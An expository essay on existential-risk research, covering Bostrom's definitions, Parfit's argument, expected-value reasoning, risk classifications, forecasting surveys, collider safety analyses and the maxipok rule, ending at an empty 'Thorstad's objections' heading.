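# How existential-risk research weighs catastrophe against progress

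## Existential risk and the field that studies it

Existential-risk research is the academic study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The field is small and has used that name for a little over twenty years. Its researchers include philosophers, economists, climate modellers and computer scientists. They ask which catastrophes are possible, how likely each one is, what humanity would lose, and what people should give up now to make such events less likely. That last question involves technological progress because most of the dangers the field studies arise from new technology, as do many of the benefits that a cautious society would have to delay or forgo.

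The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or the "permanent and drastic destruction of ...". An existential catastrophe is the event itself. Because the destruction must be permanent, a disaster from which survivors could later recover does not qualify, however terrible. An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, since the definition also covers lost potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify.

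Global catastrophic risk is a wider term than existential risk. Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, concede that it has no sharp definition and use it for anything that might do "serious damage to human well-being on a global scale". As rough bounds, they exclude an earthquake that kills 10,000 people and include an influenza pandemic that kills 10 million, even if some region escapes.

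Disease can cause either kind of catastrophe. The 1918 influenza was a global catastrophe, but humanity recovered, and Bostrom points out that neither the influenza nor the two world wars show up much on a graph of world population over the last century. An engineered pathogen that killed everyone would be an existential catastrophe, because nobody would be left to recover. Existential risks are therefore the most extreme global catastrophic risks, and they differ from the rest because they would close off humanity's future.

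Researchers still argue about the wording of Bostrom's definition. "Potential" is vague, and some would rather define an existential catastrophe by how much expected value it destroys. Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the alternatives and the difficult question of whose probabilities an expected-value definition should use. Bostrom's version is clear enough for most purposes.

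### Parfit's three outcomes

Much of the case for treating extinction differently from other disasters goes back to a thought experiment by the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He asked which difference is greater, the one between peace and the 99% war or the one between the 99% war and extinction.

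He expected most people to say that the first gap is greater. If deaths are the measure, they are right. In a world of eight billion people, the gap between peace and the 99% war is 7.92 billion deaths, and the gap between that war and extinction is another 80 million.

In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit thought the second gap "very much greater" because the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If 80 million people survive and rebuild, nearly all of civilised history is still to come, whereas extinction would end it after those few thousand years. Parfit compared the possible history to a day, of which humanity has so far used a fraction of a second (five thousand years out of a billion corresponds to about 0.4 seconds out of twenty-four hours).

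The argument depends on the survivors recovering. If the remnant left by the 99% war could never rebuild, that war would already be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, and the second gap would be smaller. Bostrom thinks that recovery should be expected, even after a global nuclear war, and that anyone who predicts a permanent collapse should explain what would prevent recovery. The argument also depends on future lives being mostly worth living. Its most contentious premise is that it would be a loss if future people never came to exist.

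### Expected value, and whose lives enter the sum

Nobody knows whether such a war will happen, so a comparison of policies has to take probabilities into account. The usual tool is expected value, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an act by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a rescue team might choose between saving 100 people for certain and attempting a harder rescue with a 20% chance of saving 1,000. The harder rescue has an expected value of 0.2 × 1,000 = 200 lives, twice that of the safe option, although it has an 80% chance of saving nobody.

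Suppose a government can fund only one of two programmes. One will certainly save a million people from a disease. The other will lower, by one in ten thousand, the chance that humanity goes extinct next year. If the government counts only the eight billion people now alive, the second programme is worth 0.0001 × 8 billion = 800,000 lives, so the disease programme is better. If it also counts 100 billion future people whose lives depend on humanity surviving, the second programme is worth 0.0001 × 108 billion = 10.8 million lives and becomes the better choice. These numbers are invented, but 100 billion future lives is low by the field's standards. Bostrom's most conservative figure is 10<sup>16</sup> lives, which assumes that a billion people live on Earth at any time for a billion years.

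Whether to count those later people depends on which of two ethical views one holds. On the impersonal view, they count. Bostrom assumes, for the sake of argument, that a life of a given length and quality has the same value whenever it occurs, and whether the person already exists or will exist only because of our choices. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, and a common version counts only people now alive. Extinction would still be terrible on that view, because it would kill all eight billion of them, but the unborn would lose nothing, because they would never exist. Someone who reasons this way will agree with the majority in Parfit's example that the first gap is greater.

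Parfit made the best-known argument against the person-affecting view. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children, so after a century or two a different policy will have produced an entirely different set of people. If a reckless energy policy leaves those people poor, they cannot complain that it made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed. The policy still seems wrong, but it is hard to explain why on the person-affecting view. The impersonal view avoids this problem, but it implies that creating a happy person is as good as saving one, which many people cannot accept.

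Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, press this last point. Writing from inside the field, at Oxford and Cambridge, they object that its best-known texts rest on a moral outlook that few people share. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results, and add that total utilitarians must be fewer still. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because one can give weight to future people without being a consequentialist, and Cremer and Kemp grant that an unpopular view may be correct. They are more convincing when they raise the practical worry that analysts who build one contested view into their definitions may pass off a moral choice as a finding about risk.

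Other reasons to care about extinction do not depend on counting future lives. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who describes the human future as a vast shared project to which people now living owe some loyalty. Such reasons make extinction worse than the deaths alone would, but they do not establish how much worse, which must be known to weigh extinction against the benefits of technology.

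The probability of an existential catastrophe is hard to estimate because there is no record of past human extinctions. Bostrom therefore treats it as the degree of belief that an ideally reasonable observer would hold on present evidence. In this sense, a dark cave is risky if you cannot tell whether a lion lives there, even if it turns out to be empty. He reports that people who have examined the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20%, and acknowledges that such figures rest on subjective judgement. One informal poll, mostly of academic experts on global catastrophic risks, gave a median of 19% for human extinction by 2100. The 19% should also be treated with caution because people who choose to study extinction are presumably more likely than others to think it probable. The Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change,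 simply assumed a risk of 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century, in order to set a discount rate.

### How the field grew

Worry about human extinction is older than the field. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) traces it through the first nuclear weapons, the atomic scientists' warnings and the disarmament campaigns around Bertrand Russell. In 1984, Parfit gave philosophers a reason to treat extinction as a separate moral problem. The philosopher John Leslie's book *The End of the World* (1996) was one of the few scholarly treatments of the subject before the field had a name.

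Bostrom (2002) introduced the term "existential risk" in *Existential Risks*, a journal article that classified scenarios for human extinction and related disasters. Two years later the American judge Richard Posner applied law and economics to the subject in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. According to Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk*, he argued on cost–benefit grounds that events which could endanger the survival of the whole human race deserve special attention. Posner thus used ordinary policy analysis to reach a concern similar to the one Bostrom had based on the value of the long-term future. The 2008 volume that Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković brought the term "global catastrophic risk" into use. In 2020 the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord published *The Precipice*, in which he tried to judge which hazards threaten humanity most and presented the ideas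 to general readers.

Institutions formed as the books were being published. Oxford had the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Cambridge has the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The United States has the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which works on how to feed people after events such as nuclear war. Much of the funding came from a few technology fortunes. According to Cremer and Kemp, by December 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy alone had given over $14 million to the Oxford institute, $99 million for work on biosecurity and pandemics, and $196 million for work on risks from AI, though not all of the AI money was for existential risks.

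The Oxford institute closed in 2024, but the Cambridge centre and the American organisations remained, and some of the work has moved closer to government. Sundaram and Mani (2025) wrote their review, *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, at the Cambridge centre with help from staff of the United Nations disaster-reduction office. In the United States, the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act led the research organisation RAND to assess six hazards, from asteroids to AI. Much of the technical work on AI never reaches a journal, and researchers instead publish and argue over it on the AI Alignment Forum and similar sites.

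Jehn and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure the field. In July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly works, for every document that mentions "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped these by how much their reference lists overlapped, removed groups on unrelated subjects (such as medical papers about the "existential risk" to a single patient), and kept 1,105 documents for review. Output rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023.

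About a quarter of each year's publications concern AI, and slightly fewer concern climate change. Nuclear war, the worry from which the field grew, does not form a group of its own. Jehn and colleagues offer the sensible explanation that scholars of nuclear war had their own literature decades before anyone coined the search terms, and do not need the new vocabulary. The count therefore describes the community that uses these two phrases rather than all research on catastrophic threats to humanity.

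The community is narrow in other ways. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contribute around 60% of the publications. Around 75% of authors are men, according to software that guesses gender from first names, and none of the ten most prolific is a woman. Several of the review's authors work at the Cambridge centre or the food-security alliance, and Open Philanthropy paid for the study, but they report these imbalances as faults that the field should correct. They sort the literature into ten groups, including governance, pandemics, and food security. None of the groups is about economic growth or the benefits of technology, though the group labels alone are weak evidence of what researchers neglect.

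### Technology as danger and as hope

Bostrom reasons that because humanity has survived asteroids and supervolcanoes for hundreds of thousands of years, they are unlikely to destroy it in the next hundred. Humanity has no such record with recent or future inventions. He concludes that the great bulk of existential risk in the foreseeable future comes from human activity, especially from technologies that would greatly extend our power over the world and our own biology. Greaves gives nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and advanced AI as examples.

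The same technologies account for much of what the field hopes to protect. In 2002 Bostrom wrote of "unprecedented opportunities and risks". When he later estimated how many people might live in the future, he added that continuing technological and moral progress could spare them much of today's disease and poverty. His definition of existential catastrophe includes a future in which humanity survives but permanently stops developing, far short of what it could achieve. A researcher who accepts these views cannot treat technology simply as a hazard to minimise.

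The benefits of scientific progress are hard to separate from its dangers. Laboratory methods that help one team design a vaccine may help another design a pathogen, and a rule that slows the second team will probably slow the first. The vaccine is likely to benefit identifiable people soon. A catastrophe caused by the pathogen is improbable, perhaps very improbable, but nothing could make up for it. Existential-risk researchers try to work out how to compare the two.

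## How possible catastrophes are classified and compared

To weigh a catastrophe against a vaccine or any other benefit, a researcher needs to know how bad the catastrophe would be and how likely it is. Bostrom drew up the field's best-known grid for judging severity. Other researchers, whose main interest is prevention, classify catastrophes by how they come about. Probabilities have been harder to estimate, and a dispute over the safety of particle colliders shows why.

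### Scope, severity and probability

Bostrom's grid classifies catastrophes by scope and severity. Scope is the size of the population at risk, from personal through local and global to trans-generational (many generations) and pan-generational (all or nearly all future generations). Severity is how badly the event affects each of those people. An imperceptible harm is one they barely notice, an endurable harm is significant but leaves life worth having, and a crushing harm kills them or permanently and drastically lowers their quality of life.

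| Event | Scope | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| A car crash that kills the driver | Personal | Crushing |
| A regional famine | Local | Crushing for those who die, endurable for those who recover |
| A pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity | Global | Crushing for those who die, endurable for most survivors |
| Human extinction | Pan-generational | Crushing |

The famine and the pandemic are hard to place on the grid, because one event can kill some people and impoverish others. In a world of eight billion people, the pandemic would kill 800 million, or 10% of the population. This is the bottom of the range that Sundaram and Mani give for global catastrophes, which is a loss of 10% to 25%. The grid classes existential catastrophes as both crushing and pan-generational.

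The grid ranks events only when they are equally likely, so probability is a third variable. Suppose the pandemic has a 1% chance of happening this century, while a physics experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. If only people now alive count, the expected death toll is 8 million for the pandemic and eight for the experiment. If the 10<sup>16</sup> future lives in Bostrom's most conservative estimate also count, and the pandemic leaves the long-term future intact, the experiment's expected toll rises to 10 million lives, slightly worse than the pandemic's. If the experiment's probability were one in a million, its expected toll would be 10 billion. A mistake about a very small probability can therefore make a huge difference on the impersonal view but hardly any on the person-affecting view.

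*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, calls Bostrom's standard for existential risk unnecessarily high because it excludes disasters that cause suffering across the planet without ending humanity. Bostrom can answer that a disaster can rank lower on his grid and still be important. The objection has more force against a funder who pays only for work on existential risks, since that funder won't pay to prevent a disaster that would kill 800 million people but fall short of the standard.

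### Four ways to lose the future

Bostrom divides existential catastrophes into four classes, one of which is extinction. He defines all four in relation to technological maturity, a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. A technologically mature civilisation could presumably settle other star systems, redesign human biology and build artificial minds.

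In Bostrom's scheme, human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Humanity includes any intelligent life descended from Earth, so people who gradually turned themselves into another species would not count as extinct. Permanent stagnation means that humanity survives but never reaches maturity. A flawed realisation means that humanity reaches maturity in a way that irreparably wastes most of what it could have achieved. For example, machines without consciousness might replace people and run a wealthy civilisation that nobody is there to enjoy. Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them for good, perhaps after meeting a hostile intelligence from elsewhere. Bostrom thinks people today can do little to prevent subsequent ruination beyond making sure that humanity reaches maturity in good condition.

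Calling a future a flawed realisation requires deciding what makes a future valuable, whereas an observer could establish that humanity had died out or stagnated without making that judgement. People who disagree about whether a world of contented machines is good or a waste will therefore disagree about whether a catastrophe has happened at all. Bostrom accepts this, and adds that even extinction is not bad by definition, since it might prevent something worse.

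Permanent stagnation matters most for the comparison with progress. Humanity could collapse and never recover, collapse and rebuild in an endless cycle, or reach a plateau where technology levels off somewhere above today's level but far below maturity. On such a plateau, everyone on Earth could enjoy the living standards of a rich country today, without war or famine, for the next billion years, while nobody ever invented anything important again. This would be a catastrophe on Bostrom's definition because humanity would have lost the chance to create astronomical numbers of very long and fulfilling lives, though few people would call it one in the ordinary sense.

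Bostrom suggests that a stable world government might make progress plateau by blocking technological change. An irreversible global ban on dangerous research might therefore be an existential catastrophe, even if it prevented every engineered pandemic. Some critics consider this biased towards technology, but a researcher who uses Bostrom's definition cannot recommend permanently stopping progress as the safe option.

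Bostrom's scheme treats a permanent halt in progress as a disaster but a very long delay as almost harmless. He calls a delay of even several million years "brief" in this context, because a mature civilisation would have billions of years in which to use its resources. Governments seldom choose a permanent halt, but they do decide whether to hold back a drug or a reactor design for five years. The stagnation class is relevant to such a decision only if the delay might become permanent, so it does not cover the harm to a patient who needs the drug within those five years. Bostrom doubts that a plateau would last, since the longer it goes on, the more likely it is that something will push humanity towards maturity or collapse.

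### Classifying catastrophes by their causes

All catastrophes in the existential corner of the grid have the same scope and severity, so the grid cannot help anyone decide how to prevent them. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) make this criticism in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* and borrow a formula from the study of ordinary disasters, in which risk equals hazard times vulnerability times exposure. A hazard is a source of danger, such as a volcanic eruption that dims the sun. Vulnerability is a weakness in society that makes people more likely to succumb, such as a lack of food reserves. Exposure is how much the hazard and the weakness overlap, for instance how many people rely on crops that the ash cloud will reach.

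Because the factors multiply, halving the vulnerability reduces risk as much as halving the hazard. For example, governments can store grain to prepare for a volcanic eruption they can't prevent. The formula is more useful for finding such opportunities than for calculation, because there is no agreed unit for a civilisation's vulnerability. Liu and colleagues use it to draw attention to what they call boring apocalypses, in which missing institutions or public distrust slowly leave humanity unable to cope. They worry that a simple technical fix for one spectacular hazard might persuade politicians that nothing more is needed.

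A safeguard can create new dangers. Surveillance with advanced AI might catch someone engineering a pandemic, but it might also help a totalitarian government find its opponents or reveal nuclear weapons whose secret locations deter an attack. A list that treats each hazard separately would include the first effect under pandemics but might omit the others.

Hazards that look unrelated can cause harm in the same way. *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2024; first published in 2018) describes a global catastrophe by the critical system that fails, how the failure spreads, and how people fail to prevent or limit it. In the paper's asteroid example, the food supply fails because dust from the impact spreads around the world and blocks sunlight, and humanity has no means to deflect the asteroid. The team sorted eight scenarios this way and found that a volcanic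 super-eruption and a nuclear war could also cause famine by blocking sunlight. A way to produce food without sunlight would help in all three cases, but an astronomer, a volcanologist and an arms-control expert might each overlook it. Avin and colleagues add that a measure useful against several risks is not necessarily a priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost still matter.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes a "decisive" hypothesis from an "accumulative" one. Toby Ord describes an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event, and writers on AI have usually imagined a superintelligent machine that quickly overpowers humanity. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller harms from AI build up and reinforce one another until society is so fragile that a modest shock causes an irrecoverable collapse. An electrical grid can fail in a similar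 way when the loss of one power station overloads the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a story set in 2040. Fabricated video and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, criminals attack power grids through household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Each problem makes the others harder to solve. The story shows how harms that people usually treat as AI ethics problems could add up to an existential catastrophe, but it is not evidence that they will. Kasirzadeh does not specify the thresholds beyond which such harms become irreversible. Without those thresholds, almost any lasting social harm could count as a step towards collapse, and researchers could not say how much of AI's benefit would be worth giving up to avoid it.

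In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) are stricter about the step from disaster to permanent loss. Their failure-mode analysis, a term borrowed from engineering, distinguishes three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human control over civilisation's direction. For each proposed route to an endpoint, they ask what starts the harm, how it spreads, why nobody stops it, and why the survivors cannot recover. Each step needs its own evidence. An AI system that brought down the world's financial system would do terrible damage, but someone who predicts extinction must still explain what would kill scattered populations that can live without banks.

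Sienicki and Sienicki express the probability of an existential outcome as the sum of two terms. The first is the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe multiplied by the chance that humanity then reaches at least one of the three endpoints. The second is the probability of reaching an endpoint without such a catastrophe. As an example with invented figures, suppose the catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would then have a 2% chance of reaching an endpoint. The first term is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.2%. If there is also a 1% chance that people gradually hand over control until they cannot take it back, the total is 1.2%, most of which comes from the gradual loss of control. Sienicki and Sienicki decline to give figures of their own.

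Studying causes helps people find places to intervene, but it can miss stagnation. Avin and colleagues look for failures that threaten humanity's ability to survive in its current form, and a comfortable but stagnant world involves no such failure. None of the three endpoints in the failure-mode analysis covers a world that keeps its population, its institutions and control of its own affairs but stops inventing. Bostrom's four classes include that world, though they offer little help in preventing a famine.

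### Where the probabilities come from

For natural hazards, researchers can count past events. Experts put the annual probability of a large asteroid impact at about one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites this figure as an example of a remote risk that governments still pay to study. Bostrom's argument from humanity's long survival can also be put in numbers. If natural causes had a one-in-10,000 chance of wiping out our species each year, its chance of lasting 200,000 years would have been about two in a billion, so the true rate is probably much lower. One weakness of this inference is that people can only look back on a history in which they survived.

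Where there is no record, researchers can build a model. To estimate whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth, astronomers combine a theory of gravity with measurements of the asteroid's position, speed and mass. Such a model is more trustworthy if it also predicts smaller, more frequent events that researchers can check. They have far less data for checking models of an engineered pandemic or a runaway AI system.

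*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that probabilities in risk management often have to come from experts' qualitative opinions, and that people must work with these opinions, however rough, whenever doing nothing is one of the choices. It compares the risks of AI with those of the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to draw on. The argument is a good reply to anyone who refuses to estimate at all, but it gives no way to decide which experts to believe. Some writers also maintain that unprecedented events leave us in deep uncertainty, where no number is reasonable.

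The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. They made forecasts alone, then worked in teams and tried to persuade one another through written arguments. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

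The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and a 1% chance of extinction. The median expert gave 20% and 6%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 3%, while superforecasters put it at 0.38%. Months of argument did little to bring the groups' estimates closer. All these figures are for mass death, which is only one of Bostrom's four classes, so they cannot be compared directly with the 10 to 20% he reported for existential risk as a whole.

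Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 yet, but in 2025 the institute scored some of the short-range questions. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did so in July 2025. Accuracy on the short-range questions had no clear relation to how much long-term risk a person expected, so trusting whoever did better on them would not settle the larger disagreement.

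In late 2023, Katja Grace and her colleagues put a similar question to 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of control. Unlike the tournament's question, this one had no 2100 cutoff and included outcomes short of extinction, so the answers are only loosely comparable. AI has advanced a great deal since both exercises, so their figures are best read as a record of what informed people thought in 2022 and 2023.

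### When the risk assessment is itself wrong

Suppose that a scientific report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues point out that the catastrophe has that probability only if the report's argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument. The probability that people should care about is then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

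The first term is the risk if the report is right, and the second is the risk if it contains a serious flaw. If the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the first term is almost exactly one in a billion and the second is one in a million (0.001 × 0.001). The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's own figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

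A one-in-a-thousand chance of serious error is not a pessimistic estimate. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests that they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Even hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong.

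Ord and colleagues distinguish errors of theory, model and calculation, all of which an assessment must avoid to be sound. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the physics of his day did not include radioactivity, which helps keep the planet warm. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but left one reaction out of their model. The bomb's yield was 15 megatons instead of the expected 4 to 8, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 to a calculation error, because two pieces of software used different units.

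Ord and colleagues used particle colliders as a real example. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened near New York, some people feared that it might produce "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of the same. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis used this reasoning to put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

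The argument that the collider was safe had a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, since nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. But when they corrected for this, they estimated the risk at below one in a trillion a year, which was lower than the original estimate. The case is good evidence that experts can overlook a gap in an important safety argument, though not that such gaps usually conceal a danger.

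The Large Hadron Collider in Geneva raised a similar fear about black holes. Its defenders had a better kind of argument, with several layers that would all have to fail for the conclusion to fail. Any black holes the collider produced should evaporate at once. If they did not, current physics suggests that they would keep an electric charge, in which case cosmic rays would already have produced similar black holes that were trapped in the Earth without harming it. If even that was wrong, dense stars would have captured such black holes and been destroyed long before reaching the ages astronomers observe.

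Ord and colleagues concluded that the safety report should not be the last word. They counted only the 6.5 billion people then alive and supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment. The probability of disaster would then have to stay below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no good reason to be so confident. Some physicists were far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the black-hole analysis, spoke at an Oxford conference of probabilities below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Such a number can describe the risk only if the argument is sound, and nobody can be that sure that it is.

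One objection to this reasoning is that uncertainty can lower a risk as well as raise it, but when an estimate is already one in a billion, almost any other value is higher. Another is that the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two possibilities cancel out. They also apply the method to their own argument. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the combined estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

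The formula is a rule of probability. The hard part is estimating P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, and Ord and colleagues agree that we have very little idea what it is. In the example above they set it at one in a thousand. If it were one in a million, the total would be about two in a billion, only twice the report's estimate. Someone who thinks strangelets are a fantasy will choose the smaller number, because a mistake in the safety argument would not make them real. The method does show that a tiny probability from a single chain of reasoning should not reassure anyone much, and that a second, independent argument is more useful than extra precision in the first.

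### Whether anyone estimates the benefits as carefully

The limit of 1,000 expected deaths in the collider example is only illustrative. Setting it properly would require asking what the collider was for and how much its discoveries might be worth. If the experiment's benefits were equivalent to saving 1,000 lives, a limit of about that size would make sense to someone who counts only people now alive. For someone who counts 10<sup>16</sup> future lives, the same probability, 1.5 in 10 million, means an expected loss of 1.5 billion lives. Ord and colleagues call for further work on the acceptable death toll and the value of future generations, but they do not estimate what physics or its applications would gain.

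Classifications by cause also leave out the benefits of risky technologies. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes six AI risks by features such as whether somebody intends the harm, and traces each from a hazard through an event to its consequences. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model's knowledge of biology. Chin notes that the same knowledge could assist medical research, but the pathway leads only to deaths and injuries. Avin and colleagues include restrictions on the spread of risky technologies among six ways to reduce catastrophic risk, and chart which critical systems each would protect. The chart omits what people could have done with the technologies. Leaving out benefits is reasonable for analysts who want to prevent accidents, but somebody else has to estimate them before anyone can say whether a restriction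 is worthwhile.

Liu and colleagues mention a proposal to make research bear the cost of the risks it imposes on everyone else, as a way of balancing those risks against its public benefits. This would require estimating both the risks and the benefits.

The correction for flawed arguments also applies to estimates of benefits, but it usually changes them less than it raises estimates of catastrophic risk. If reviewers give a new vaccine a 50% chance of working, a one-in-a-thousand chance that they are mistaken hardly changes that figure. The same chance of a mistake can raise a one-in-a-billion estimate of risk a thousandfold.

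Technology can also bring improbable benefits of enormous value, and in those cases correcting for possible errors in the analysis favours technology. A line of research that looks almost certain to be useless might one day stop a pandemic that would otherwise have killed everyone, and an analysis that puts the chance of this at one in a billion is as likely to be wrong as the collider report. In the pencil example, it is reasonable to assume that the remote dangers of acting and of not acting cancel out. Vaccine research and asteroid deflection involve specific mechanisms on both sides, and somebody would have to estimate each of them. Forecasters could start with easier questions whose answers they could later check, such as how many deaths a new vaccine technology will prevent in the next ten years.

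## Maxipok and the expected-value argument for putting survival first

Bostrom thinks existential catastrophe is so bad that avoiding it should nearly always come first. If he is right, people have less need to estimate the benefits of technology carefully. His decision rule, maxipok, reflects this view and is short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome". He counts an outcome as OK if it avoids existential catastrophe, so following the rule means choosing whichever act makes such a catastrophe least likely. Unlike maximin, which ranks acts only by their worst possible outcomes, maxipok depends on probabilities.

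Bostrom recommends the rule only for "impersonal moral action", when somebody wants to help humanity as a whole rather than their own family or country. He also calls it a rule of thumb and "not a principle of absolute validity", since people have moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe. He offers it as a way to set priorities because, he argues, altruism is scarce and people should use it where it does the most good.

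Maxipok supports faster technological progress, rather than caution, if that improves humanity's chance of reaching technological maturity safely. Bostrom compares humanity to a rocket that has left the launch pad but not yet escaped the Earth's gravity. The rocket could save fuel and hover for a while, but it would then crash, so it does better to burn fuel faster and reach space.

However, the rule gives no weight to the direct benefits of progress. Under it, a new malaria drug matters only if it makes existential catastrophe less likely, however many people it cures. Bostrom argues that even if someone saved a billion lives, the indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, would almost certainly matter more than the lives themselves. The rule also ignores differences between OK outcomes, and William MacAskill and Guive Assadi have criticised it for this.

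### The argument for the rule

The expected-value argument for maxipok has four main premises:

1. If humanity avoids existential catastrophe, the future could contain an enormous number of good lives.
2. Those lives count as much as present ones, as the impersonal view holds.
3. An existential catastrophe would forfeit all or most of their value.
4. People now alive can change the probability of an existential catastrophe.

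The argument also assumes that people should compare acts by their expected value. If so, even a very small reduction in risk can be worth a great deal. Bostrom starts from his most conservative estimate of the future, 10<sup>16</sup> lives, and supposes that somebody lowers existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10<sup>−8</sup>. The expected value of that reduction is 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million lives.

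Bostrom's other estimates are much larger. If people could settle planets around other stars, he thinks the future could contain at least 10<sup>34</sup> years of human life. This assumes that one planet for every thousand stars could support a billion people for a billion years. If future minds ran on computers, there could be 10<sup>52</sup> lives of ordinary length. He then supposes that this last figure has only a 1% chance of being right and that someone lowers existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point. He values that reduction at 10<sup>20</sup> lives. His inputs actually give 10<sup>52</sup> × 0.01 × 10<sup>−20</sup> = 10<sup>30</sup> lives, but the error hardly matters because either figure is far larger than the benefit of any ordinary good deed.

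### Why safety outweighs speed

Technological progress would make such a large future possible, so the same numbers seem to be a reason to hurry. Bostrom (2003) takes up this argument in *Astronomical Waste*. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. If each star could sustain 10<sup>10</sup> people, the supercluster would hold 10<sup>23</sup> people at a time. With lifespans of about a century, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10<sup>13</sup> (ten trillion) potential lives. If minds ran on computers, the loss would be about 10<sup>29</sup> lives per second.

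Total utilitarians judge outcomes impersonally, by the total well-being they contain. Bostrom concludes that, on this view, safety matters far more than speeding up technology, though someone who holds it might put speed first. His reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, while the delays that people today could cause would last for years or decades. He estimates that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

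A simple calculation gives roughly this exchange rate. Suppose a settled supercluster would last a billion years and be equally valuable every year. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value, and so would one extra percentage point of existential risk. A ten-year delay would lose one part in 100 million. A total utilitarian should therefore accept a ten-year delay if it lowers existential risk by more than a millionth of a percentage point.

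The calculation assumes that delay only postpones the future, but delay can also change the risk. If waiting exposes humanity to an extra ten years of the 0.1% annual extinction risk that the Stern Review assumed, it adds about one percentage point of risk, a million times the break-even amount. The calculation shows how highly a total utilitarian should value safety, but not whether going slower is safer.

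Bostrom used "astronomical waste" to mean the value lost through delay, which he thought was enormous but almost irrelevant to what a total utilitarian should do. Many later writers use the phrase to mean the loss of the future through extinction, as the reference entry *astronomical waste* points out.

### Thorstad's objections

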